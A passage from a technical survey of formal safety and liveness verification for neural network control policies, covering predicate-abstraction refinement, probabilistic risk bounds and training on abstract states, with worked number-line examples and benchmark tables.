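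The tool needs these earlier conditions because splitting only the group where the problem appears may not remove the abstract path. Suppose a path goes left and then right, and the repair splits the middle group with "x is below 4". If the first group contains both 4 and 5, going left, which subtracts 1 from x, leads to 3 and 4, so the abstraction still has a step from the first group into each half. The weakest precondition of "x is below 4" under "left" is x − 1 < 4, or "x is below 5", which splits the first group too by separating 4 from 5.

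If the problem appears after i steps, the algorithm adds at most i + 1 predicates: the statement itself and one precondition for each earlier position. The truth value in the start group then determines the truth value after i steps.

### The refinement algorithm

The algorithm takes as input the start group of the abstract path and the list of action outcomes along it. Vinzent and colleagues leave out the intermediate groups because several abstract paths can share a list of outcomes, so one repair can handle more than one path.

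1. Ignore the network. For longer and longer initial parts of the path, use the solver Z3 to check whether some start state in the start group can follow that part and then satisfy the guard of the next outcome. At the end of the path, check the unsafe condition in place of a guard.
2. If one of these checks fails, add the guard or unsafe condition that no run could satisfy, together with its weakest preconditions, and end the round.
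3. If every check succeeds, Z3 has found a complete run of the environment from a start state to an unsafe state. Evaluate the network on each state of this run in turn and compare its choice with the action on the path.
4. If the network agrees every time, report the run as a proof that the policy is unsafe.
5. At the first disagreement, add predicates that separate this state from others in its group, together with their weakest preconditions, and end the round.

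None of the solver calls in these steps contains the network. Step 3 only evaluates it on known inputs, which takes almost no time.

Step 5 uses simple thresholds as predicates because the exact predicate, "the network picks this action", is impractical. *Neural Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, a 2022 workshop paper by Vinzent and Hoffmann with an earlier version of the method, explains that each exact predicate would add another copy of the network to the transition tests, and PPA depends on having only one. There are two ways to choose the thresholds.

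Concretization exclusion separates the state s from every other state. For each variable, it adds one predicate for values below the value in s and one for values above it. If s is x = 3, the new predicates are "x is at most 2" and "x is at least 4".

Witness splitting separates s only from the witness. For each variable on which the two states differ, it adds one threshold at the witness's value. If s is 3 and the witness is 4, the new predicate is "x is below 4". With 20 variables, exclusion would add up to 40 predicates even before any preconditions, while witness splitting would add at most 20.

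### Three rounds on the number line

Here is the complete run with witness splitting, starting from an empty set of predicates.

In round one, all seven states from 0 to 6 are in a single group. It contains start states and unsafe states, so the abstraction has an unsafe path with no steps. Step 1 looks for a state that is both at most 3 and at least 5. None exists, so the algorithm adds the unsafe condition itself, "x is at least 5".

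Round two has two groups, and the abstraction has a step to the right from the lower group into the unsafe one, with 4 as its witness. Step 1 finds that going right from the start state x = 3 leads to 5. But the network goes left at 3, so the path is spurious because of the policy. Witness splitting compares 3 with 4 and adds the predicate "x is below 4".

In round three, the tool has the same two predicates and three groups as the proof by hand, so it finds no abstract path out of the start group and reports that the policy is safe.

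Concretization exclusion would also finish in round three, but with a fourth group, because it would needlessly separate 3 from the other start states. If "right" moved only one place, round two would end at step 2. The weakest precondition of "x is at least 5" would then be "x is at least 4", which splits the states at the same point as "x is below 4" without referring to the network.

### Why testing one run per round is enough

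Many real runs can match the same start group and list of outcomes. The algorithm tests only the one that Z3 returns, so it can dismiss a path as spurious even when another run along that path is real. An exact test would need a formula with one copy of the network for every step, as in bounded model checking.

The algorithm can pick the wrong run, as happens in a variant of the example where the unsafe states begin at 4 and the network goes right from 3 upwards. This policy is unsafe because a run can start at 3 and go to 5. With the predicate "x is at least 4" in place, the abstract step to the right matches two runs of the environment, from 2 to 4 and from 3 to 5. If Z3 returns the run from 2, the algorithm wrongly treats the path as spurious, because the network does not go right from 2. But the witness is 3, so the repair adds "x is below 3" and puts 3 in its own start group. The abstraction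 still has an unsafe path from that group, and only the real run from 3 to 5 matches it.

The mistake delays the verdict but does not make it wrong. An over-approximation includes every real run, so the loop cannot report "safe" while a real unsafe run exists. The loop reports "unsafe" only after checking an actual run against the network.

Vinzent and colleagues prove that the delays cannot go on forever, because every repair splits at least one group. Their argument compares the tested run with the witnesses for the abstract steps. Before the repair, the first state of the tested run shares a group with the first witness. Each witness's successor also shares a group with the next witness, since otherwise the abstract path would not exist. After the repair, at least one of these pairs no longer shares a group. Each variable has a limited range of whole numbers, so there are finitely many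 states and possible splits. In the worst case, every group ends up with a single state, and every abstract path is then a real run. The method is therefore complete, though the guarantee does not cover how long it takes.

### Spending less time on each round

Only the last round of a safety proof has to build the whole reachable abstraction. Every earlier round can stop as soon as it finds one unsafe abstract path, so it finishes sooner if it searches the paths most likely to be unsafe first.

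The tool estimates how far each group is from being unsafe by counting the predicates whose truth value in the group differs from the value the unsafe condition requires. With the two predicates from the number line, an unsafe state must make "x is at least 5" true and "x is below 4" false. The start group differs on both and scores 2, the group containing only 4 scores 1, and the unsafe group scores 0. The search always expands the group with the lowest score next.

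The tool also reuses results from earlier rounds. If no step led from one group to another, none leads between parts of those groups after a split. If a step did exist, its old witness still proves a step between the new groups that contain the witness and its successor.

Vinzent and colleagues tested these additions on the 27 networks left in the earlier planning benchmarks after excluding Racetrack, again with limits of 12 hours and 4 GB. Witness splitting settled 20 of them with both additions and 13 without the directed search. For one network with 8 blocks, the directed search reduced the time to find an unsafe run from 28,757 seconds to 169. Reusing earlier results usually helped only a little, and it slowed the tool on one of the 8-block proofs.

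The two repairs are closer in performance. Witness splitting settled all 17 networks that concretization exclusion settled and three more, but exclusion was faster on 11 of the 17. Vinzent and colleagues prefer witness splitting because it scales further, and the three extra networks support this. But exclusion can also be faster on harder cases. On the 64-neuron cost-ignoring network with 6 blocks, it took 1,148 seconds, while witness splitting took 5,934.

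### Comparison with nuXmv

nuXmv is an established model checker for hardware and software. It has no special support for neural networks, so Vinzent and colleagues translated each network into its input language as ordinary constraints. They tried six of its methods, including two forms of bounded model checking and two forms of predicate abstraction with automatic refinement.

Witness splitting settled 20 networks and proved 14 of them safe. None of the nuXmv methods proved any network safe, although all except plain bounded model checking can do so in principle. nuXmv's explicit predicate abstraction, the method most similar to PPA, did not finish on any network.

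On the six unsafe networks, the result depends on the problem. The table gives times in seconds, using the fastest nuXmv method in each case.

| Network and neurons per layer | Steps in the unsafe run | Witness splitting | Fastest nuXmv method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 blocks, cost-aware, 16 | 2 | 169 | 8 |
| 8-puzzle, cost-ignoring, 16 | 2 | 281 | 17 |
| 8-puzzle, cost-aware, 16 | 4 | 8,039 | 811 |
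| Transport, 16 | 1 | 1.3 | 246 |
| Transport, 32 | 1 | 64 | 1,500 |
| Transport, 64 | 1 | 1.4 | 16 |

nuXmv was about 10 to 22 times faster on the first three. Vinzent and colleagues put their own advantage on Transport at two orders of magnitude, but against the fastest nuXmv method that is true only of the 16-neuron network. For the other two the factors are about 24 and 11. All of these unsafe runs are very short, which suits bounded model checking. Someone who mainly wants to find mistakes would do well to run it first, and turn to PPA when it finds nothing.

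An "unsafe" verdict here also ignores probability, so one improbable sequence of failed moves is enough to condemn a policy.

The 14 safety proofs cover a narrow range of policies, with 12 for Blocksworld and two for the 8-puzzle. Jain and colleagues later reported that the 8-puzzle networks never reach the goal. The Transport networks never reach their goal either.

Network size remains the main obstacle. The tool settled all nine networks with 16 neurons per layer, six of the nine with 32, and five of the nine with 64. Because the loop starts without predicates, it has to work through the coarsest abstractions first, and each test of the network takes longest there. The largest cost-ignoring network for 8 blocks reached only five rounds and 14 predicates in its 12 hours. The loop gets past this stage with smaller networks. The 16-neuron network for the same problem needed 32 rounds and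 64 predicates.

Only 7 of those 32 rounds included a repair for the network's choices (policy-induced spuriousness). The rest dealt with steps that were impossible in the environment, as was usual in the safety proofs. In the 32-neuron Transport case, by contrast, 20 of the 22 rounds repaired policy-induced spuriousness, even though the unsafe run has a single step. Vinzent and colleagues suspect that the loop was gradually approaching the right start state, as in the example where Z3 first returned 2 instead of 3.

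### Thresholds and the network's decision boundary

The decision boundary separates the states where the network picks a given action from the states where it doesn't. On the number line, the threshold "x is below 4" matches it exactly. Vinzent and colleagues acknowledge that in general their thresholds only approximate the boundary, and leave a precise description to future work.

A two-variable example shows how poor the approximation can be. Let x and y both range from 0 to 6, and suppose the network goes right when x + y is above 6. If the tested run reaches x = 1, y = 1 and the witness is x = 5, y = 4, witness splitting adds "x is below 5" and "y is below 4". The state x = 4, y = 3 still shares a group with x = 1, y = 1, although the network goes right only in the first. To separate the two sides completely, the tool would need all six thresholds for each variable, which would put each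 of the 49 states in its own group. The single predicate "x + y is above 6" would separate them with two groups. PPA can handle linear predicates like this one, but the policy repairs never produce them.

A proof does not always need the complete boundary, so the practical effect is hard to predict. The predicates are less useful as explanations, though, because where each threshold falls depends on which states the solvers happened to return.

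*Policy-Specific Abstraction Predicate Selection in Neural Policy Safety Verification* (Vinzent, Wu and colleagues, 2023), a workshop paper, tries to choose better thresholds by identifying which variables affect the network's output. Suppose the number-line policy also receives a second variable y that doesn't affect its output. If the tested state and the witness have different values of y, witness splitting adds a useless threshold for y as well as the one for x.

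The new method borrows a test from VeriX, a tool that explains image classifiers by finding the parts of an image that determine the answer. The test starts at the witness and lets some variables move part of the way towards the tested state while holding the others fixed. If the network's action cannot change, the moving variables are irrelevant at that distance. The method uses the solver Marabou to check whether each variable, from the least to the most influential, can be added to the irrelevant set. A binary search then finds, to within 5% of the full distance, the smallest distance at which at least one variable matters. Only the variables that matter get new thresholds.

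Vinzent and colleagues also tried placing the threshold at the witness, halfway to the tested state, and at the distance that the binary search had found. They compared seven configurations on 18 networks, with ten random seeds each. One configuration chose both the variables and the thresholds at random.

Configurations that used the VeriX test had the best average time on seven of the 16 networks that at least one configuration settled. Those that split on all variables were fastest on average on five, those that used a simple measure of influence on three, and random choice on one. On nine of the 16, every configuration, including the random one, had a time within the same order of magnitude as the best. Vinzent and colleagues call the results "highly inconclusive" and suspect that their benchmarks are too small to show the benefit of a better choice.

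Selecting variables could greatly increase or reduce the time for a single network. It reduced the average for the 32-neuron cost-aware network with 6 blocks from about 32,000 seconds to 8,200, but raised the average for the 4-block network of the same kind from 1,400 seconds to 10,000. A run that timed out counts as 24 hours in these averages. Of the three threshold positions, keeping the threshold at the witness worked best overall.

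The method became more selective, but this saved little work. For the 16-neuron cost-ignoring network with 6 blocks, the policy repairs added 10 predicates on average, down from 18. The ordinary repairs added more, so the final number of predicates stayed at 38, and the average number of rounds rose from 21 to 30.

The repeated runs also suggest that the earlier figures are imprecise. The comparison with nuXmv gives only one time per network. For the 32-neuron cost-aware network with 6 blocks, that time was 1,324 seconds, but the same method averaged about 32,000 seconds over ten seeds. The 32-neuron cost-ignoring network with 8 blocks timed out in the comparison, but the later average implies that one run in ten proved it safe. Random variation seems unlikely to explain nuXmv's failure to prove any network safe, but it could explain modest differences between configurations, such as those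 between the two repairs.

### Other policies and other ways to search

The refinement loop also works for the decision-tree policies of Jain and colleagues. On these policies, nuXmv and PPA performed about the same on several problems, and some nuXmv methods were faster when the policy could choose only among possible actions. nuXmv's explicit predicate abstraction still failed on every problem. Its other methods probably did so badly on networks largely because the network had to be translated into ordinary constraints.

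Jain and colleagues also verified neural policies for Turtlebot, a small robot with distance sensors. Earlier work had checked a single decision, whether the network would ever drive forward when directly in front of an obstacle. Jain and colleagues extended this check to runs that start K steps from the nearest obstacle. For the safe network, verification time stayed constant as K grew, which they attribute to PPA finding the same small reason for safety at every distance. The automatically chosen predicates seem to capture something simple about this policy, unlike the long lists of thresholds in the planning problems. For the unsafe network, verification became harder as K grew.

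The robot's sensor readings are real numbers, so there are infinitely many states to separate, and the argument that the loop must end no longer applies. The model also over-approximates how the readings change as the robot moves. A safety proof still holds for the modelled robot, but an unsafe run found in the model may be impossible for that robot.

For tree policies over whole numbers, it may be better to avoid predicates. *Safety Verification of Additive Tree Ensemble Policies via Symbolic Search* (Schubert and Höller, 2026) uses binary decision diagrams, which can store a very large set of states as a compact graph. The search begins with the set of all start states and repeatedly adds the states that the policy can reach in one more step. It stops when the set contains an unsafe state or when a step adds nothing new. The set is exact, so the search produces no spurious counterexamples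 and needs no refinement.

To work out which states lead where, the tool needs the region of states in which the policy picks each action. A decision tree is a series of threshold tests, which translate directly into a diagram. The fastest version of the tool computes these regions only for the states it has just reached. On two tree policies for the cost-aware problem with 6 blocks, it took 138 and 12 seconds, against 3,153 and 2,118 for PPA. It settled 27 of 30 policies and PPA settled 26, so the advantage is mostly in speed. Schubert and Höller tested only trees and whole-number variables. A neural network mixes all its inputs in weighted sums, which are much harder to store compactly in such diagrams, so the tool cannot yet replace PPA for neural policies.

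## Bounding the probability of an unsafe run

The proof that the number-line policy never reaches 5 or 6 assumes that every move works as intended. Suppose instead that "left" subtracts 1 from x with probability 0.9 and slips, adding 1, with probability 0.1. The network still goes left when x is 3 or less and right when x is 4. A run that starts at 3 can now slip to 4 and then go right to 6, which is unsafe.

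The property "never unsafe" is therefore false for this policy, and the methods described so far would not distinguish it from one that fails every time. Many probabilistic systems have this problem, because some sequence of unlucky outcomes usually leads to an unsafe state. A more useful requirement limits the risk, for example by requiring that the probability of ever becoming unsafe is at most 0.2 from every start state.

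### Calculating the risk state by state

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a transition system in which each action available in a state has a probability distribution over next states. This distribution depends only on the current state and the action. Once a policy chooses the actions, the MDP becomes a Markov chain, in which each state has one distribution over next states.

For the slippery number line, write r(x) for the probability that a run from x ever becomes unsafe. At 0 the run ends, so r(0) = 0, and at 4 the network goes straight to 6, so r(4) = 1. The other states give three equations:

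- r(1) = 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × r(2)
- r(2) = 0.9 × r(1) + 0.1 × r(3)
- r(3) = 0.9 × r(2) + 0.1 × 1

The solution is r(3) ≈ 0.111, r(2) ≈ 0.012 and r(1) ≈ 0.001. The worst start state is 3, so the policy meets a limit of 0.2 but not one of 0.1.

Programs called probabilistic model checkers do this calculation for large models. In *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Gross and Spieker (2024) use one such program, Storm, on policies that choose actions at random. Their tool begins at the initial state, runs the network there, and adds every state that an action with nonzero probability can lead to. It repeats this for each new state until no more appear. In their small grid example, the policy picks "up" with probability 0.3, and "up" leads to cell B with probability 0.2, so the chain moves to B with probability 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06.

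The tool only runs the network on one state at a time, so it doesn't need to encode the ReLUs, and the size of the network hardly matters. One of the test policies has two layers of 1,024 neurons. The number of reachable states matters much more. The largest model, a simplified version of the video game Crazy Climber, has 40,960 states and took 1,313 seconds, nearly all of it spent building the model.

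The same game shows why the tool has to follow unlikely actions too. If it follows only the policy's most likely action in each state, it computes a collision probability of 0, although the actual policy's probability is 1. The property has no time limit, so even a small chance of a bad move can add up to near certainty if it keeps recurring.

### What coarse groups do to a risk

Grouping states reduces the number of cases but raises the bound on the risk, because the abstract model allows the worst state in a group at every step. Suppose one state in a group has a 0.1 chance per step of becoming unsafe and the other states have none. If an abstract run stays in the group for ten steps, the 0.1 chance can apply at each step, so the bound is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 0.65. A real run that spends only one of those steps in the bad state has a risk of 0.1.

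The effect is worse with no time limit. The predicates "x is at least 5" and "x is below 4" were enough for the original number-line proof. On the slippery version, they group 0, 1, 2 and 3 together, and the abstraction allows a 0.1 chance of slipping from this group to 4 at every step, although a slip to 4 is possible only from 3. An abstract run can stay in the group, with the same chance at each step, until it slips, so the bound is 1.

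Giving 3 its own group leaves the bound at 1. The group of 0, 1 and 2 then has a 0.1 chance of returning to 3 at every step, so an abstract run still reaches 4 eventually. Separating 2 as well also leaves the bound at 1, because 0 and 1 are still together and the abstraction ignores the fact that a run ends at 0. The bound falls to 0.111 only when all four states have their own groups.

### Abstract steps with probabilities

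*Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) extends PPA to check limits on risk, the probability of reaching an unsafe state. The policy still picks the action, but the model can include two kinds of uncertainty about the result. Some outcomes have known probabilities. Others are merely possible, and for these the method assumes an adversary, a rule that always makes the choice most likely to lead to an unsafe state. The policy is safe if the risk stays within the limit for every adversary and every start state. This verdict concerns the worst start state, and the average risk over all start states may be much lower.

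An abstract step now leads to a distribution over groups instead of a single group. With the two predicates above, going left from the group of 0 to 3 gives two abstract steps. The first comes from state 3 and has a 0.9 chance of staying in the group and a 0.1 chance of moving to 4. The second comes from states 1 and 2 and stays in the group whether or not the move slips. The adversary can choose either step each time the run is in the group.

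The transition test still looks for one real state, and its formula still contains one copy of the network. The formula is now longer because it has to cover where every random outcome leads from that state. This adds little computation, since actions in these problems have few outcomes. On a fixed set of predicates, Vinzent and colleagues found the probabilistic version only slightly slower than the older one.

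The abstraction is still an over-approximation, so if no abstract adversary can achieve a risk above the limit, the policy's real risk is also within the limit.

### A counterexample made of many paths

One unsafe run is enough to refute the requirement "never unsafe", but it can take several runs to show that the probability of an unsafe run exceeds a limit. Suppose the limit on the slippery number line is 0.105. The run that slips immediately from 3 to 4 has probability 0.1, which is below the limit. The run that goes from 3 to 2, slips back to 3 and slips again to 4 has probability 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009. Together the two runs have probability 0.109, which exceeds the limit.

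An abstract counterexample is therefore an adversary and a start group whose total risk exceeds the limit. This total may come from infinitely many paths, but finitely many always suffice to exceed the limit, so the tool collects them one by one, starting with the most probable. It then has to find out whether the real system can produce the same total. As in the 2023 refinement loop, a single path can fail because of the environment or because of the network's choices, and the same repairs apply. A set of paths can also fail in two new ways:

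- All the paths may be possible, but only from different start states in the group, so that no single start state has enough risk.
- The paths may have a common start state when the tool ignores the network, but none when the network chooses the actions.

In the number line example with a limit of 0.2, the most probable abstract path slips to 4 at once, and this path is real. The next most probable path goes left and then slips to 4. No real run does this, because going left from 3 or below leaves x at 2 at most, and one slip then takes it no further than 3. This is the only abstract path that matches no real run, and splitting 3 from the lower states removes it.

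Failures that involve the start states need a different method. Suppose two abstract paths each have probability 0.3, but one is real only from start state A and the other only from start state B. If A and B are in the same group, the abstract risk is 0.6, while the real risk is 0.3 from either state. The tool detects this with a MaxSMT solver, which looks for the solution with the greatest total weight. Here, the solver looks for the start state from which the real paths have the highest total probability. If that total is too low, the tool adds thresholds that separate the start states of the different paths.

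Doing the same with the network included would require a MaxSMT solver that can handle networks, and few exist, so Vinzent and colleagues use a simpler check. They test whether the policy can produce every path in the best set found without the network, all from the same start state. If it can, the counterexample is real. If it can't, a smaller set might still be a real counterexample, so the tool can miss one and refine the abstraction unnecessarily. As in the older loop, this takes extra time but cannot cause a wrong verdict, and the loop is still guaranteed to end.

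### Closing in from both sides

The same procedure can estimate the risk without a preset limit. The highest risk in the current abstraction is an upper bound on the real risk. The total probability of any set of paths that the policy can actually produce from one start state is a lower bound.

The tool starts with a limit of 0 and an initial estimate of the interval from 0 to 1. When it finds enough real paths to break the current limit, it raises the lower bound and tries a higher limit. When the paths are spurious, it refines the abstraction, which may reduce the upper bound. It stops when the two bounds are within 0.05 of each other. If it runs out of time first, it can still report its current interval. It keeps the predicates it has found and reuses them for later limits.

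Checking one limit directly can be faster than proving it during a search for bounds. For a 32-neuron network with four blocks, proving that the risk is at most 0.5 took 399 seconds directly and 1,145 seconds during the search. But when applicability filtering restricted the same network to possible actions, the direct check ran out of time or memory, while the search proved the limit in 2,056 seconds, probably because the easier limits tried earlier had already produced useful predicates.

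### Results on the planning problems

Vinzent and colleagues changed the earlier planning problems so that chance affects safety. Blocks can fall onto the table, where their number is limited, tiles can slip into forbidden positions, and a truck carrying more than one package can drop one. The network sizes and the time and memory limits are unchanged.

The tool finished on 16 of 32 cases. In six of them it found an upper bound well below 1, always without applicability filtering.

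| Problem | Neurons per layer | Bounds on the risk | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 blocks, cost-ignoring | 16 | 0.37 to 0.41 | 18 |
| 4 blocks, cost-ignoring | 32 | 0.25 to 0.27 | 33 |
| 4 blocks, cost-ignoring | 64 | 0.17 to 0.19 | 7,553 |
| 4 blocks, cost-aware | 16 | 0.34 to 0.36 | 44 |
| 4 blocks, cost-aware | 32 | 0.27 to 0.28 | 1,145 |
| 6 blocks, cost-ignoring | 32 | 0.27 to 0.30 | 14,227 |

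In the other ten finished cases, the risk was at least 0.95. These cases show that the policy is dangerous from some start state, but they give little evidence of how well the abstraction can bound risk from above, since an upper bound of 1 holds for any policy.

Of the 16 unfinished cases, five had an interval narrower than 0.3, which can still be useful. Ten stopped with a lower bound of 0.1 and an upper bound of 1, including all four Transport cases and six of the eight for the 8-puzzle. Their upper bound had not moved in 12 hours. One possible reason can be seen in the slippery number line, where the upper bound stays at 1 until the groups are almost single states.

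The lowest upper bound in the set is 0.19. The experiments show that the method can measure a substantial risk quite precisely on the smallest problems. A designer would usually want proof that the risk is below one in a thousand, or even lower, and the experiments don't show whether the method can provide that.

Counterexamples with many paths were one of the main obstacles. In eight cases the tool collected more than 10,000 paths, and six of those did not finish. Applicability filtering made this worse by producing many improbable paths, and only four of the 16 finished cases used it. Vinzent and colleagues suggest that storing sets of paths more compactly could help.

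### Were the model checkers given a fair test?

The 2026 experiments also include five established probabilistic model checkers: Storm, PRISM, PET, ePMC and Modest. None accepts a neural network as input, so Vinzent and colleagues translated each network into a model component that computes its neurons step by step. Three don't support real-valued variables, so they rounded the network's numbers for those checkers. Almost every attempt ran out of time or memory. The exception was Storm, which took 180 seconds on the 16-neuron cost-ignoring network with six blocks, while probabilistic PPA took less than 80.

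This is good evidence against translating networks into a model checker's language, but weaker evidence against model checkers themselves. Gross and Spieker avoid the translation by running the network outside Storm and passing Storm only the finished chain. The comparison does not include their approach. Storm's one success came from its explicit engine, which lists states individually, so on at least that problem the policy reaches few enough states to list. Gross and Spieker's approach would probably fail on the larger problems, where explicit enumeration ran out of memory in the 2022 experiments.

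### When the policy itself chooses at random

In the planning problems, the network always picks the same action in a given state, but the action's outcome is random. In *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bacci and Parker (2022) instead study networks that output a probability for each action, and each action has a certain outcome. Their state variables are real numbers, so the states can't be listed individually. They group the states into template polyhedra, which are regions with flat faces whose directions are fixed in advance.

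The network's action probabilities vary within a region, so it might brake with probability 0.95 in one corner and 0.7 in another. Bacci and Parker bound each action's probability over the whole region using mixed-integer linear programming, a form of optimisation that can represent each ReLU with an on-off variable. This produces an interval Markov decision process, in which a step has a range of probabilities instead of a single one. In the example, the model allows a 0.3 chance of not braking at every step in the region, even if a real run rarely enters the corner where braking is least likely. To reduce this effect, the method splits regions, guided by samples of the network's output.

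The result is an upper bound on the probability that a run becomes unsafe within a chosen number of steps. Using the low ends of the intervals does not necessarily give a lower bound, so a high upper bound may reflect either a dangerous policy or coarse regions. In tests on networks with two hidden layers of 32 or 64 neurons, over 6 to 20 steps, the bounds ranged from 0.0 to 0.63, depending partly on how coarse the regions were. The checks that finished took minutes.

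Katz, Julian and colleagues had also combined a network verifier with an MDP for aircraft collision avoidance, in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021). The verifier finds which advisories the network could give in each region, and the MDP then allows any of them. They too split the regions that matter most for safety.

The three main approaches need different things from the system and the network.

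| | Gross and Spieker | Vinzent and colleagues | Bacci and Parker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where chance enters | Policy and environment | Environment, with an adversary for unknown probabilities | Policy |
| State variables | Discrete | Whole numbers in limited ranges | Real numbers |
| Use of the network | Runs it on one state at a time | Encodes its weights and ReLUs | Encodes its weights and ReLUs |
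| Length of run | Unlimited | Unlimited | At most k steps |
| Result | The risk from one initial state | Lower and upper bounds for the worst start state | Upper bound |

If the policy reaches only tens of thousands of states, building the chain is best because it gives the risk itself and works with networks of any size. Probabilistic PPA becomes worthwhile when there are too many states to list or too many possible starting states. For real-valued states, only the interval method applies directly, but it covers only a short time span, which is a serious restriction.

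Bacci and Parker's analysis is difficult largely because a network can behave differently across a region. In *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies with Abstract Training*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) remove this variation by training the network on the regions themselves, so that a single evaluation gives the action probabilities for every state in a region. They report tighter upper bounds over longer runs than the previous best method. However, their method cannot check an existing network, because the designer has to choose the regions before training.

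## Training on abstract states to check more than safety

A safety proof does not show that a policy ever reaches its goal. Reaching the goal is a liveness property, and abstraction makes liveness harder to prove than safety. One approach is to train the network on groups of states from the start, as Yang and colleagues did for risk. Another is to prove progress with a function whose value decreases at every step.

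### Why an abstract run can wait forever

On the number line without slips, the network goes left whenever x is 3 or less, so every run from a start state reaches 0. To prove this by abstraction, we can give the goal its own group with the predicate "x is at most 0". The other start states, 1, 2 and 3, form a second group. This group has a step to the goal, because of the real step from 1 to 0, and a step to itself, because of the real steps from 3 to 2 and from 2 to 1. The abstraction therefore allows a run that stays in the second group forever, although every real run leaves it within three steps.

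The abstraction is still sound for liveness. But an extra abstract run makes a safety proof fail only if it reaches an unsafe state, whereas any extra loop outside the goal makes a liveness proof fail. Such loops are very common, because if a step moves the state by less than the width of its group, some states in the group remain in it, and the abstraction then has a loop from that group to itself. A controller that acts many times a second takes small steps, so its groups have to be small too.

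One remedy is to add the predicates "x is at most 1" and "x is at most 2", which turn the abstraction into a chain from 3 to 2 to 1 to 0, with no loop. Every start state now has its own group, and a line with 1,000 positions would need 1,000 groups.

The other remedy is a ranking function, which assigns each state a number that must fall at every step until the run reaches the goal. If the numbers are whole and never negative, they cannot fall forever. Here x itself works. An SMT solver can look for a state between 1 and 3 where the policy's step fails to reduce x, or where the policy picks an impossible action and the run ends early. It finds none, and the same check with one copy of the network would do for a line of any length. (With real numbers, the function must fall by at least some fixed amount each time. Otherwise it could go from 1 to 1/2 to 1/4 and so on without ever reaching 0.)

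Finding the function is the hard part. Many researchers now train a second network to find it, but the first method here uses smaller groups.

### One action for each group

In *Learning on Abstract Domains*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2021) divide the range of each state variable into intervals, so that each group is a box. The network receives the ends of the intervals instead of the exact state. One of their test problems is the mountain car, which is too weak to drive straight up the hill to its right and must first roll left to gain speed. If the car is at position 0.19 with speed 0.01, it might be in the box with positions from 0 to 0.2 and speeds from 0 to 0.02. The network then receives the numbers 0, 0.2, 0 and 0.02. It receives the same numbers for every other state in the box, so it outputs the same action.

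The rest of the training is ordinary. The action moves the car from its exact state, the car earns its usual reward, and a standard learning algorithm updates the weights.

This makes verification much simpler. To find the steps out of a box, the tool runs the network once to get the action. It then uses the equations of motion to compute a new box that encloses every possible next state, and adds a step to each existing box that the new one overlaps. No solver has to analyze the neurons, so the size of the network and its activation function hardly matter. Policy-induced spuriousness also disappears, because the network outputs the same action for the tested state and any witness in the same box.

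Some boxes still have self-loops. If the network pushes right in the example box, a car at position 0.1 with speed 0.01 moves to position 0.11 and slows to about 0.009, so it is still in the box. In 2021, Jin and colleagues addressed this by making the boxes very small from the beginning. For the mountain car, position intervals were 0.00001 wide and speed intervals 0.000001 wide, which gives about 25 billion boxes over the full range. Starting at rest from positions within a range of just 0.0001, the car reached only 1.3 million of them, and the model checker Spot proved in 1,154 seconds that it always gets to the top. When they allowed a disturbance of up to 0.0001 in position at each step, the tool had to visit 3.9 million boxes and took about an hour.

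The number-line problem also occurred in a test with a pendulum balanced upright. The property to check was "whenever the angle is at most 0, the angular velocity is eventually at least 0", meaning that the pendulum swings back after tilting to one side. The check failed because the enclosing boxes were too large and allowed a run in which the velocity stayed negative. Proving a safety property of the same pendulum, that the angle stays within 90 degrees, took two seconds.

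The tool could not finish checking the two tasks with the most variables, which were balancing a pole on a cart and keeping a line of four cars from colliding. It reached its limit of 10 million boxes after about four hours on the first and about six on the second. It had found no violation by then, but a partial search does not prove that there are none.

### Refining the boxes and training again

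*Trainify* (Jin, Tian and colleagues, 2022) starts with large boxes and splits them only where a proof fails. After a round of training, the tool builds the transition system and checks it against the required properties. If they all hold, the tool stops. If not, the model checker returns the boxes where a property fails, the tool splits them, and training resumes on the new set. This is a CEGAR loop, except that refinement can change the policy as well as the abstraction.

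The properties are written in ACTL, a temporal logic limited to statements about all runs, as Clarke and colleagues' theorem requires. ACTL can express "always", "eventually" and "until", as in "stay within bounds until the target is reached".

The refinement loop for already trained networks tests whether a counterexample is real, but Trainify does not. Jin and colleagues argue that such a test would be difficult because the starting state that leads to a bad box is known only to lie somewhere within a box. They instead split every bad box and accept that some rounds will be unnecessary. Trainify can therefore prove that a policy is correct but not that one is wrong, and its loop is not guaranteed to end.

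It also splits boxes only along variables that appear in the property. This limits the number of boxes but can miss the cause of a failure. For example, the property "the car eventually reaches the hilltop" mentions only position. If the car is at rest near the bottom of the valley, in a box with speeds from 0 to 0.02, and the network pushes right, then after one step the car has the same position and a speed of about 0.0008. It is still in the same box, and splitting positions will never remove this loop. Either the speed intervals must be narrower than 0.0008 from the beginning, or retraining must change the action.

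For systems with many variables, Trainify can also merge boxes that differ only in variables the property does not mention. This is sound but has a similar weakness. The mountain car passes the same positions twice, first rolling left and then climbing right. If boxes ignore speed, these two movements can form a loop in which the abstract car rocks back and forth forever.

The tool's soundness is also slightly in doubt because it finds the edges of each enclosing box with SciPy, a general numerical library. A numerical optimiser can stop at a local maximum instead of the global one, which would make the box too small and leave out real steps. This seems unlikely to matter much with small boxes and smooth equations, but a strict proof would need guaranteed bounds.

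### Results on six control tasks

Jin and colleagues trained networks for six standard control tasks, both with Trainify and in the ordinary way. They checked the ordinary networks with Verisig 2.0, a tool that encloses the reachable states step by step. The table gives verification times in seconds for the three liveness properties and for two safety properties over a limited number of steps. B1 and B2 are small nonlinear benchmark systems, and Tora is a cart on a spring. Trainify's times are averages per round.

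| Property | Hidden layers | Trainify | Verisig 2.0 on ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car reaches the hilltop | 2 × 16 | 26.8 | 45.5 |
| | 2 × 200 | 29.1 | 3,709 |
| B1 reaches its target | 2 × 20 | 89.0 | 4.6 |
| | 2 × 100 | 66 | 28.2 |
| B2 reaches its target | 2 × 20 | 1.2 | inconclusive |
| | 2 × 100 | 1.3 | inconclusive |
| Tora stays within bounds | 3 × 100 | 1,132 | 1,271 |
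| | 3 × 200 | 1,242 | 6,829 |
| Pole on cart stays up | 3 × 64 | 3,266 | not supported |

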